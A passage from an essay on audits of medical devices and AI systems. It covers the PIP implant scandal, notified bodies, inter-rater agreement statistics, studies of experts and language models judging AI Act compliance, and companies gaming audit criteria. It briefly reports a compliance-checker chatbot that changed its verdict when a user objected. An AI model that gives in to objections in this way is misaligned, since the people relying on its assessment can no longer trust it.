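The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. A French authority discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

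Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. The law at the time required notified bodies to carry out "appropriate" inspections periodically and said that they "may" make unannounced visits. A German appeal court ruled that announced visits were sufficient if nothing had aroused suspicion.

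In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies have no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The Court reasoned that these bodies need some discretion, but that their duties would be "a dead letter if the degree of discretion knew no limits". They must therefore be alert, and once a body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can stand.

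This rule limits assessors' discretion only after a warning sign appears, and a manufacturer that hides fraud well gives none. In Schmitt's account, the evidence was in the invoices, which TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to read. The rule is still defensible, because reading every client's invoices would cost a lot and rarely find anything. Randomly checking a few clients each year would have cost less and still created a risk of discovery.

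The judgment concerns medical devices, so it does not bind auditors under the Digital Services Act. But the duty to be alert supports Holznagel's argument that those auditors should test more in response to an investigation.

The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure in order to protect patients. It left the conditions for compensation to national law, so a body might owe damages for the same work in one member state but not in another.

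### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested notified bodies with an invented metal-on-metal hip implant. Reporters modelled it on one that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide. Their file stated that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. They presented the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for price quotes.

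Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which reproduces the BMJ's press release, reports that the fake hip's design passed as acceptable for use in patients. Only a few certification bodies would have insisted on a clinical study, and many could not explain what form one should take. Prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. An official at one Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and a Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. Cohen's *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (2012) describes how the search for a certificate led to an office block in Seoul, where three legally separate companies offered certification and consultancy under one umbrella.

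The notified bodies gave different answers about whether the same hip implant needed a clinical study, which is good evidence of discretion. A manufacturer may choose its notified body, so it could have taken the implant to one that didn't require a study. The investigation does not show how 14 complete reviews would have turned out, since the reporters were mostly asking for price quotes. Journalists also have reason to print the most embarrassing remarks.

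### How different were the bodies' decisions?

For *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*, Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025) asked 40 notified bodies about their decisions on high-risk devices between August 2012 and May 2021, and 13 replied. The table covers the five that reported issuing the most certificates. Some of the figures are estimates.

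| Notified body | Certificates issued | Applications refused | Share refused | Certificates with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 1,000 | 200 | 17% | 25 |
| B | 563 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| C | 441 | 75 | 15% | 4 |
| D | 305 | 35 | 10% | 0 |
| E | 118 | 5 | 4% | 0 |

The bodies that gave figures refused about 11% of applications overall. At that rate, body B would have refused about 63, but it refused none, which chance cannot explain.

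But the bodies may have had very different clients. Body B may have specialised in simpler implants, or its weaker applicants may have withdrawn before it could refuse them. A refusal may also have nothing to do with the quality of the evidence. In more recent figures from the European Commission, 55% of 1,149 refused applications were for devices outside the body's designated scope, and another 28% were incomplete or had the wrong classification. A body with a narrow scope could therefore have a higher refusal rate even if its reviewers were no stricter.

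The bodies also differed in their use of conditions. Ten of the 13 had never issued a conditional certificate. One body, which is not in the table, issued them for three new kinds of device that lacked long-term data or other evidence, including a pacemaker without leads. It required the manufacturers to enter every implant in a registry, run a follow-up study and report every three months. Based on the studies, the body cancelled one certificate and lifted the conditions on another, while the third study continued. Conditional certificates meant this body did not have to guess whether the evidence was "sufficient".

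### Did the reforms make decisions more consistent?

In 2013, the European Commission responded to the breast implant scandal with two documents on notified bodies. In one, a recommendation on audits, it acknowledged that the bodies differed in how they interpreted the law and how they behaved, and it set benchmarks for their assessments and unannounced visits. The Medical Device Regulation later required unannounced audits at least once every five years. The notified body must also test an "adequate" sample of devices, so it still has to decide how many are enough.

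The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. A joint team of experts from the Commission and other member states now examines each applicant alongside the national authority. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* explains that authorities must also review a notified body's clinical assessments to check its conclusions, and that the body may not sell advice on a device it is assessing.

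This scrutiny reduced the number of bodies. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that it fell from 75 to 58 in the years after the hip investigation, and that only 11 bodies had qualified under the new regulation by February 2020. By October 2025 there were 51, all but six of which had also worked under the old rules.

Some changes made the rules less precise. The Medical Device Coordination Group, where member states coordinate their approach, publishes answers to questions about notified bodies. MDCG (2019) notes that the new regulations dropped the fixed waiting periods before a former consultant could work as an assessor, except for people who had worked for the same company or group. In other cases, the notified body has to judge whether the consultant is impartial.

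The European Commission concluded in its December 2025 evaluation that the regulations had not yet achieved the intended harmonisation. Manufacturers and other businesses tended to disagree that assessments had become more harmonised. The Coordination Group's guidance by then ran to more than 100 documents, but only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought it made the law clearer.

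Most of this evidence is opinion from people who chose to respond, and manufacturers facing stricter demands have reason to complain. The Commission also lacks consistent figures from before the reform, so nobody can calculate whether the differences grew or shrank. The differences may have become more visible because the new rules require more clinical evidence, which gives reviewers more to disagree about.

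Official decisions on disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies about a device's risk class became rarer under the new device regulation. National authorities reported 167 decisions in 11 countries between 2014 and 2021 under the old rules, and 23 in nine countries under the new ones. The Commission cautions that fewer disputes may not mean clearer law, since cost and delay can also discourage companies from pursuing them. It also notes that no major safety crisis has occurred since the reform. Stricter rules for designating notified bodies may have removed the worst ones without making the rest agree with each other.

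Differences in supervision may be part of the explanation. National authorities monitor notified bodies without direct central oversight, and their procedures vary. The number of faults recorded when a body applies for designation also differs significantly between member states. The authorities have to judge whether a body has "sufficient" staff and expertise, just as the body has to judge whether a manufacturer has "sufficient" evidence.

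BioMed Alliance wants reviewers, regulators and clinical experts in each field to agree on common approaches and publish their decisions. For rare and complex devices, it would give every review to a single expert or small team. That would remove differences between bodies, but manufacturers could not turn to another reviewer if the team made a mistake. Notified bodies are also making proposals. Their European association, Team-NB (2026), coordinated task forces on subjects including how authorities designate and monitor notified bodies.

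### The questions device assessors ask about AI

Device assessors started examining AI without waiting for the AI Act. In November 2024, the German notified bodies' alliance (IG-NB) and Team-NB published a joint questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*. It covers a product's life from planning to decommissioning and lists the legal provisions and standards that support each question.

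Many of the questions leave it to the manufacturer to define a vague term. For example, the bodies ask whether it has defined "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for any measuring function. The manufacturer has to choose a number and defend it, which gives the reviewer something definite to challenge.

Other questions are easier to satisfy. For example, a manufacturer could answer yes to "Does the manufacturer consider risks arising from bias of the model?" after a single meeting. Jin and colleagues found the same weakness in the American standard for DNA software.

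The most demanding of these questions is whether the manufacturer has derived its "quantitative quality criteria based on the state of the art". If the manufacturer of the melanoma detector requires it to find 90% of melanomas, the reviewer can ask which rival products or studies of dermatologists support that figure. BioMed Alliance considers the "state of the art" subjective too, but two reviewers who disagree about it can at least compare the same studies.

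Team-NB and IG-NB also ask whether the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risks of AI compared with conventional methods. That comparison gives the reviewer a baseline, which the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy lacks. The reviewer still has to decide how to weigh, say, faster diagnosis against more false alarms.

The questionnaire is voluntary and sets requirements for a manufacturer's processes, not for the product itself. But it states fairly firmly that notified bodies do not currently consider devices that keep learning in use to be certifiable, unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the limits of their original validation. The bodies reached this position without a rule from legislators, because manufacturers had struggled to prove that such devices complied. This suggests that assessors can settle some questions among themselves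 when they share their experience.

In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB expects its members to need access to manufacturers' datasets and, if necessary, to independent data for additional tests. Independent data would let a reviewer measure how well a detector works instead of checking how the manufacturer measured it. If two notified bodies used the same independent dataset, their results would also be easier to compare.

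Manufacturers of AI devices will have to follow two sets of vague requirements. In June 2025 the Coordination Group and the AI Board, which represents member states under the AI Act, published answers to common questions, mainly for manufacturers, in *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (MDCG and AIB, 2025). The answers are not binding, and the two groups plan to keep updating them. They also note that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices. If it is adopted, device reviewers' existing habits would matter even more.

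### Certifying the company instead of the product

A company can also have its AI management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The certificate covers how the company manages AI within a stated scope, such as "development of recruitment software", but not how well the software performs. The company assesses its own risks, selects controls and justifies omitting any that the standard lists. The auditor then checks whether the management system meets the standard and works as described.

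Auditors grade the faults they find, called nonconformities, as major if they cast doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct them. Certificates normally last three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year.

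The grading leaves room for judgement. Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting tool has a procedure that requires a test of human oversight before every release. If the company skipped one test out of 12, most auditors would probably call that minor. If it skipped four, one auditor might see four isolated lapses and another a procedure that doesn't work. If it ran all 12 but recruiters caught only 30% of the planted mistakes each time, it might still pass, provided it had recorded the results and followed its own rules for dealing with them.

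ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies, which must have auditors who understand AI and allow enough time for each audit. National accreditation bodies regularly check that certification bodies meet such requirements by examining a sample of files, interviewing staff and watching auditors at work. These checks can expose an incompetent auditor or a rushed audit, but watching one audit does not show whether another certification body would have graded the same four lapses differently.

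Bodies that assess products need different skills from those that certify management systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, examine how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for the bodies carrying it out. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies covers both the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. An auditor with experience of ISO/IEC 42001 may be well prepared to assess the management system but poorly prepared to assess the documentation.

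### Notified bodies under the AI Act

A body can carry out third-party assessments under the AI Act only after a member state has verified and designated it, then notified the Commission and the other member states. This applies even if the body already has a certificate or accreditation, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains on its *Notification* page.

It is unclear how many bodies had completed this process by late 2026. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the designation procedure and the competences applicants need. Device assessors are an obvious source of candidates, and GÖG (2026), Austria's public health institute, counted 53 notified bodies designated under the EU's two device regulations.

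Experience with medical devices suggests that designating bodies under the AI Act will be slow. Designation under the Medical Device Regulation took 1,041 days on average, although the most recent body to qualify needed only 745. The AI Act's rules on designation took effect on 2 August 2025. A body that applied that day would qualify in August 2027 at the faster pace, before the duties on biometric systems begin in December. At the average pace, it would qualify in June 2028, six months after those duties begin. The AI Act does not use the joint assessment teams required for devices, which should save some time, but those teams took no part in the two slowest steps of device designation.

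## Do assessors reach the same verdict on the same system?

Certificates from different notified bodies mean the same thing only if those bodies would reach the same verdict on the same system. Refusal rates can't show whether they would, because each body sees different products. DSA audits can't show whether auditors would agree either, because each platform hires one auditor at a time. To measure agreement, several assessors have to judge the same case independently. There are no high-risk assessments under the AI Act to compare yet, so researchers have mostly used invented files and similar tasks.

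### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two auditors each judge the same 100 systems.

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First auditor fails | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 systems, but two auditors who never looked at the systems would also agree fairly often. The first passes 75% of systems and the second passes 70%. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both pass a system 52.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.70) and both fail it 7.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.30), which makes 60% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, compares the agreement above that level with the most that was possible:

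*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the auditors agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The table shows that the first auditor failed 25 systems and the second passed 10 of them. If the first auditor fails a provider's system, there is therefore a 40% chance that the second would pass it.

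Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of assessors and copes with missing ratings. It is

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings at random. For the two auditors above, alpha is 0.376, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also take account of how far apart two ratings are. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff's guidelines treat 0.80 as good and advise against relying on data with an alpha below about 0.67.

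Both measures depend on the mix of cases. Suppose two auditors assess 100 systems. They agree on 95 passes and one fail, and disagree on the other four, with each auditor failing two. They agree 96% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.31. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, prefers Gwet's AC1 for such cases, because it assumes that assessors agree by chance only when they are uncertain. It gives about 0.96 here. The low kappa is still informative, because both auditors failed only one of the five systems that at least one of them failed. A regulator probably cares most about those five systems, so a study of agreement should publish the whole table of verdicts.

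### Six legal experts and 120 files

*AIReg-Bench* provides the most direct evidence on the AI Act. The researchers had a language model write 120 extracts from technical documentation. Each extract described an invented high-risk system and covered one of five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The researchers steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and put a subtle violation in the rest.

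Six legal experts, ranging from a law student to qualified attorneys, rated how likely each system was to comply, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Each file went to three of them, who were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on it. All six had attended a training session on the Act.

Their alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's minimum. Two of the experts caused much of the disagreement, because one leaned 0.92 points towards low scores and another leaned 0.60 points towards high ones. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers were right to keep them in the results, because an authority can't ignore a notified body for being stricter than the others. Still, a general difference in strictness is relatively easy to detect by comparing assessors' average scores, provided they receive similar cases.

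The experts disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, which require "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The experts could also mark a case as difficult to assess but rarely did, so they may not have realised which of their judgements a colleague would dispute. If so, auditors could miss cases that need a second opinion.

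Even assessors who give the same score can disagree about what is wrong. One file described software that predicts road hazards. Suburban and low-income districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports in the data, and the software underestimated the risk there. The provider had documented the problem, partly corrected it and warned users about the rest. One expert gave the file a 2 and two gave it a 3. Of the two who gave it a 3, one complained that the file did not describe the effect of the corrections, and the other thought that warning users about the remaining gap was not enough. Reporting the effect of the corrections might satisfy the first, but the second would want the provider to fix the software.

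Real auditors might agree more than these experts did, because they have more experience, can ask the provider questions, and will eventually have harmonised standards to work from. But they might agree less, because they also choose what to test and how, whereas the experts all read the same extract. The researchers also made the files differ widely in quality, which tends to raise alpha. Real providers all want to pass, so more of their files will probably be close to the borderline.

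Another study of legal experts found a similar level of agreement. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) asked three attorneys to compare 18 sections of AI documentation with 18 articles from the AI Act and California's consumer privacy law. The attorneys scored each of the 324 pairs from 0 to 5 on how badly the section departed from the article and on how relevant it was to the article. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement as roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pairs instead of from the assessors. It was 0.59 for violations and 0.64 for relevance, so the attorneys disagreed almost as much about whether a section was relevant as about how badly it departed from the article.

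### What a fixed rubric can and can't do

Legal experts who apply only the text of an article have a lot of room to disagree. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) removed much of that room in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Both used the same written rubric, the same frozen copy of the code, and the same list of which files counted as evidence for each control.

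The assessors gave identical scores in 18 of the 30 cases (60%), for a kappa of 0.41. In 11 of the other 12, their scores were one level apart. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.73.

Scores one level apart can produce opposite verdicts. If a control needed at least a 1 to pass, the two assessors' published scores would lead to different verdicts in seven of the 30 cases. If it needed at least a 2, they would differ in five. A regulator who wants to know how often a provider's result depends on the assessor should therefore look at agreement around the pass threshold, which a weighted kappa can overstate.

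The assessors mostly disagreed when a document described a practice but no file proved that it happened. For example, a project's documentation might describe scanning for vulnerabilities, but the project might have no automatic check that blocks unsafe code. One assessor would give credit for the description, while the other would want to see the check. This is the difference between a control and a test, and the assessors still disagreed about it because their detailed rubric did not specify which was required for every item.

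Assessors can disagree even when they have written criteria and have practised together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as depression and psychosis. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm, on five-point scales with a written description of each point. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement, still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on attention deficit disorder.

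The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response was clear about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including almost all of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the strict rater said a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient rater was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

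Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible principles. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third stressed the user's cultural background. Averaging their scores would produce a number that reflects nobody's clinical judgement. The researchers recommend that developers keep such disagreements visible when they use expert ratings to train or test AI.

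That advice is sensible for research, but a regulator eventually has to give one answer, which would be fairly easy here. Once someone with authority decides whether the chatbot must identify itself as an AI, both psychiatrists could check for the reminder and would nearly always agree. They disagreed about what the rule should be, so practice at applying the rubric would not have settled the dispute. The study had only three raters and did not concern legal compliance, so it provides little evidence of how often auditors have disputes of this kind.

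The study also gives a reason to be cautious about splitting a vague requirement into parts. The psychiatrists scored the severity and likelihood of potential harm separately, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. They seem to have formed an overall impression of the risk and used it for both. An auditor scoring 48 sub-requirements could do the same, which would make the report look more detailed than the judgement behind it.

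### Would more detailed rules help?

Replacing vague words with precise rules does not always make assessors agree more. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing-home regulation in the United States, where inspectors worked with hundreds of detailed rules, and Australia, which had 31 broad standards on matters such as whether residents lived in a homelike environment. It found that the vague Australian standards were more reliable.

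They call this a reliability paradox, because making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less so. Each precise rule may be easy to apply, but inspectors can't keep hundreds of them in mind during a visit, so they tend to concentrate on different ones. Two inspectors may then cite the same home for entirely different faults, whereas with 31 standards both can consider every one.

The comparison does not prove that vagueness makes inspectors agree, because the two countries also differed in how inspectors worked, including how much they discussed their findings with each other and with the staff of the homes. The lesson probably still applies to an AI audit with a fixed budget. Software can now remind auditors of every item on a list, a help that inspectors in the 1980s did not have, but it doesn't give them the time to investigate 500 items properly.

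A study of company ratings helps show where precision is most useful. Investors buy ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance, but agencies often rate the same company very differently. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. They attributed the differences to three sources.

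- Scope covers which subjects an agency includes. Two auditors of the CV-sorting tool would differ in scope if only one of them counted the correct rankings that recruiters wrongly overturned.
- Measurement covers how an agency measures a subject that others also include. One auditor might measure oversight with planted mistakes and the other by interviewing recruiters.
- Weight covers how much each subject counts towards the total. Two auditors with identical results might still differ over how much worse results for older applicants should matter.

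Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence between ESG ratings, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. If AI audits are similar, specifying what auditors measure and how would make their verdicts far more consistent than specifying how they combine the results. The comparison is loose, because ESG agencies compete by selling their own methods and no law specifies what they must measure. Weights could also matter more in an audit that ends in a pass or a fail, because a small change in the total score can reverse the verdict.

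### Are language models more consistent?

A language model can read a technical file in seconds. Yang and colleagues' tool checks a system's documentation against five laws in under two minutes for about $3, while their attorneys took almost nine hours on average to rate the 324 pairs. If models also gave consistent verdicts, regulators could afford to have every file assessed several times.

*AIReg-Bench* gave ten models the same files and instructions as the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts best, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 against their median score. It was within one point of that score on all but seven of the 120 files. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

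This figure is not directly comparable with the experts' alpha of 0.651, because it is a different statistic and the median of three scores removes much of the individual experts' harshness or leniency. A fairer test on 60 of the files compared the model and each expert with the remaining experts. In about 91% of cases, Gemini's score was at least as close to the remaining experts' scores as the human's was, so the model's result was not just an effect of using the median. But a language model also wrote the files, from instructions that specified a violation. Real documentation may be harder to judge because the important fact could be missing or buried in an appendix.

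The scores also depend on the choice of model. The model o3-mini matched the experts least well, scoring 54% of the files higher than they did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, its scores were less generous but matched the experts' scores less well overall. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.92 down to 0.45 for o3 and o3-mini, which are both from OpenAI. A provider could therefore get a different assessment if the scoring model changed, even to another from the same supplier.

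Models, like people, reach different verdicts when they apply vague text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge whether 5,000 chatbot responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48% of the responses, and each of the other two found one in about 36%. Each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42.

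The researchers wrote the test questions to force difficult trade-offs, so ordinary responses would probably have caused fewer disputes. But most of the disputes were about what the text meant, not about something a judge had overlooked. In one case, a user asked how a bank calculates lending risk, and the chatbot gave a simplified example. One judge accepted this as education, while another treated it as financial advice, which needed a disclaimer. Two human auditors could easily disagree in the same way.

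A single model that judges the same case repeatedly gives much more consistent verdicts. Shergadwala had models check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The yes-or-no verdicts agreed across repeated runs more than 99% of the time, but the reasons varied more. When the judge had to count words, as few as about 19% of runs gave the most common reason. For example, the judge could decide every time that a text was within the limit but give a different word count each time.

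Stable reasons matter in an audit because a reviewer must be able to follow how the auditor reached the verdict, and a provider must know what to fix. For judgements of tone and style, the stability of the reasons ranged from 35% to 83%. Those figures may exaggerate the problem, since the setting had to be strict enough to tell 155 words from 156 and could therefore also treat two phrasings of the same reason as different. Either way, Shergadwala's main recommendation is convincing. Ordinary code should check everything it can, such as word counts, and language models should handle only what requires interpretation.

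The free tools already available to companies are much less capable than the best models in these experiments. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, most of which are online questionnaires with fixed rules. Ten covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the vague requirements. In 48 reports from eight of the tools, an average of about 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely".

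Tao and colleagues did not calculate how often the checkers agreed, but they found that one gave inconsistent answers. A chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The change undid a mistake in this case, but a checker that gives in to objections would be a poor judge of a provider that is sure it complies.

### Two auditors can agree and both be wrong

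All of these studies measure whether assessors agree, not whether they are right. Suppose 100 employers each use a different CV-sorting tool, every tool has a working override button, and everyone accepts that recruiters must catch at least 70% of a tool's mistakes for oversight to be effective. Recruiters catch 85% of the mistakes at 80 of the employers and 55% at the other 20.

Two auditors who only check the button will pass all 100 tools, so they will agree completely but be wrong about 20. Two other auditors each plant 20 bad rankings at every employer and pass the tool if recruiters catch at least 14. Chance affects the results of such small tests, so these two will agree on only about 92 tools, but each will judge about 96 correctly. A regulator that rewarded auditors only for agreeing with each other would push them towards checking buttons.

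Auditors need to agree, because when two of them reach opposite verdicts on the same system against the same requirement, at least one must be wrong. But high agreement does not show that a criterion has construct validity.

Many vague terms have no established correct verdict to check assessors against. *AIReg-Bench* uses the instruction to include a violation only to vary the files, not as the correct answer. It compares models with the median expert, so a model that copied the experts' shared mistakes would get a perfect score. Only a court can finally settle what "sufficiently representative" means, and none has done so. Auditors can check their verdicts against outcomes only where a requirement has a measurable purpose. For example, if the tools they passed reject good older applicants as often as the tools they failed, the criterion is poor, even if the auditors agree.

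### Ways to reduce disagreement

Decision rules are the simplest remedy. After Huang and colleagues' assessors had compared scores and reviewed the evidence again, they kept the lower score wherever the evidence was still ambiguous. This rule produces a single result and gives projects a reason to keep better evidence, but it also makes the assessment stricter. In the first table, 60 of the 100 systems would pass if both auditors had to approve, compared with 85 if one approval were enough. Both rules are clear, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to approve a bad system or reject a good one.

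Decision rules are most useful for recurring disputes, such as whether a written description counts as proof that something happens. The nursing-home study suggests that writing a rule for everything is a mistake.

A library of worked cases could help with disputes that are harder to settle with a rule. Each entry would give the facts, the evidence, the verdict and the reasons, and ideally a change in the facts that would have reversed the verdict. Auditors would want to know, for example, whether the road-hazard software would have passed if the neglected districts had supplied 25% of the incident reports instead of 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreements between judges to find where a text needs clearer definitions or more examples. By the same logic, auditors would learn more from the credit-scoring file with scores of 1, 5 and 5 than from a file that everybody gave a 5.

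A library of assessed files could use invented ones, since notified bodies must keep real files confidential. *AIReg-Bench* has already published 120 invented files with the experts' reasons. An authority would still need to choose between the verdicts where experts disagreed. Otherwise, auditors could each cite the expert they agreed with.

Auditors can also calibrate their judgement by assessing cases together. The psychiatrists' 90 minutes achieved little, but a much longer programme had better results. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes a randomised trial that the legal scholar Daniel Ho ran with food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. For about four months, half of the inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, scored each one separately and then discussed their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time. The department used these disagreements in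 weekly meetings to find the confusing parts of the health code and write guidance on them.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. The inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but the study doesn't show which part of the programme worked. The inspectors also had one employer that could settle disagreements, whereas notified bodies are separate companies that compete for clients, so an authority would probably have to organise the joint assessments and issue the guidance.

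Blind re-audits would show whether these measures were working. An authority would have a second auditor repeat a random sample of finished audits without seeing the first verdicts. Ho's results suggest the authority should expect a lot of disagreement at first.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If 100 re-audits gave the results in the first table, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.375 would run from about 0.16 to 0.59. With 400, it would run from about 0.27 to 0.48. *AIReg-Bench* cites an estimate of €7,500 for one assessment under the AI Act. At that price, 100 re-audits would cost €750,000 and 400 would cost €3 million.

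The authority could save money by having a language model read every file and sending a human only where the model and the auditor disagree. That would catch some mistakes but miss any that the model and the auditor share. Yang and colleagues' tool, for instance, tended to underestimate the more serious violations. The authority should therefore still choose at least some re-audits at random.

Splitting the re-audits into two groups would also help. In one half, the second auditor would receive the first auditor's evidence and decide only the verdict. In the other half, the second auditor would start from scratch and choose the tests too. If auditors agreed much more often in the first half, most of the inconsistency would come from how they gather evidence, and a standard test method would be the best remedy. If they disagreed just as often with identical evidence, the authority would have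 to clarify the requirement itself.

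## Can criteria be made hard to game?

Re-audits can show how often auditors disagree, but they won't help much if companies have learned what every auditor accepts. A company games a criterion by meeting it without achieving the requirement's purpose. This isn't always dishonest, since a provider that tries several test sets and keeps the one with the best result may sincerely believe it has found the right test.

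The maker of the CV-sorting tool, or an employer that uses it, could game an audit at six points.

| What the company influences | How it could do so | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule applies | Give the tool's score no more weight than the interview, so that a law like New York's does not cover it | New York employers decided for themselves whether the law covered their tools |
| What the words mean | Count a mistake as "caught" once a recruiter has opened the CV | Platforms gave their DSA auditors their own definitions of "timely" |
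| Which data and metrics count | Report the one sample in which older applicants did well | One New York audit used random numbers as applicants' scores |
| What counts as evidence | Write an oversight policy but leave recruiters no time to follow it | Laboratories could "address" a topic in the DNA standard with little testing |
| Who judges | Ask several auditors for quotes and hire the most lenient | Notified bodies disagreed about whether a fictitious hip implant needed a clinical study |
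| How the system behaves during the test | Give recruiters extra time on the day of the audit | Meta deleted the scam adverts that regulators were searching for |

### What Goodhart's law covers

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now usually simplify Goodhart's law to say that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

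When nobody audits oversight, employers with a written oversight policy may have more careful recruiters, because careful employers tend to write things down. Once auditors pass employers for having a policy, careless employers write one too, and the policy no longer distinguishes them from the careful ones.

The law also applies when a provider picks a sample for its favourable result or treats a test differently from ordinary work. A tool's results on a sample normally give some indication of its results in use, but much less in these cases.

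Goodhart's law does not really cover the other forms of gaming. An employer that argues its way out of the legal requirement has no target to hit. A company that supplies a lenient definition chooses the measure instead of distorting an existing one. A lenient auditor may have good measurements and still report something else. Finding better measures or using more of them, the usual response to Goodhart's law, does little about any of these three.

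### Is every criterion open to gaming?

The experience with fixed formulas and with company definitions suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Companies gain from passing an audit whether or not their product is good.
2. A company can meet a precise criterion to the letter without achieving its purpose.
3. Whoever interprets a vague criterion can bend it in the company's favour.
4. Every criterion is either precise or vague.
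5. Therefore companies can and will game every criterion.

The claim about companies' gains is mostly right for hiring, since rejected applicants are not the customers. It is weaker where buyers can see the results. A hospital that keeps finding cancers its melanoma detector missed will eventually stop using the detector, even if it is certified.

How easily a company can satisfy the letter of a precise criterion depends on what the criterion measures. A criterion that requires a written policy is easy to meet. But if the criterion limits the number of good older applicants an employer turns away over a year, the easiest way to meet it may be to turn away fewer. Precision also helps auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other industries, including a study in which more rule-based standards reduced errors by Belgian financial auditors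 and made them more independent. It also cites evidence that very detailed standards encourage box-ticking and leave auditors less able to handle unusual cases.

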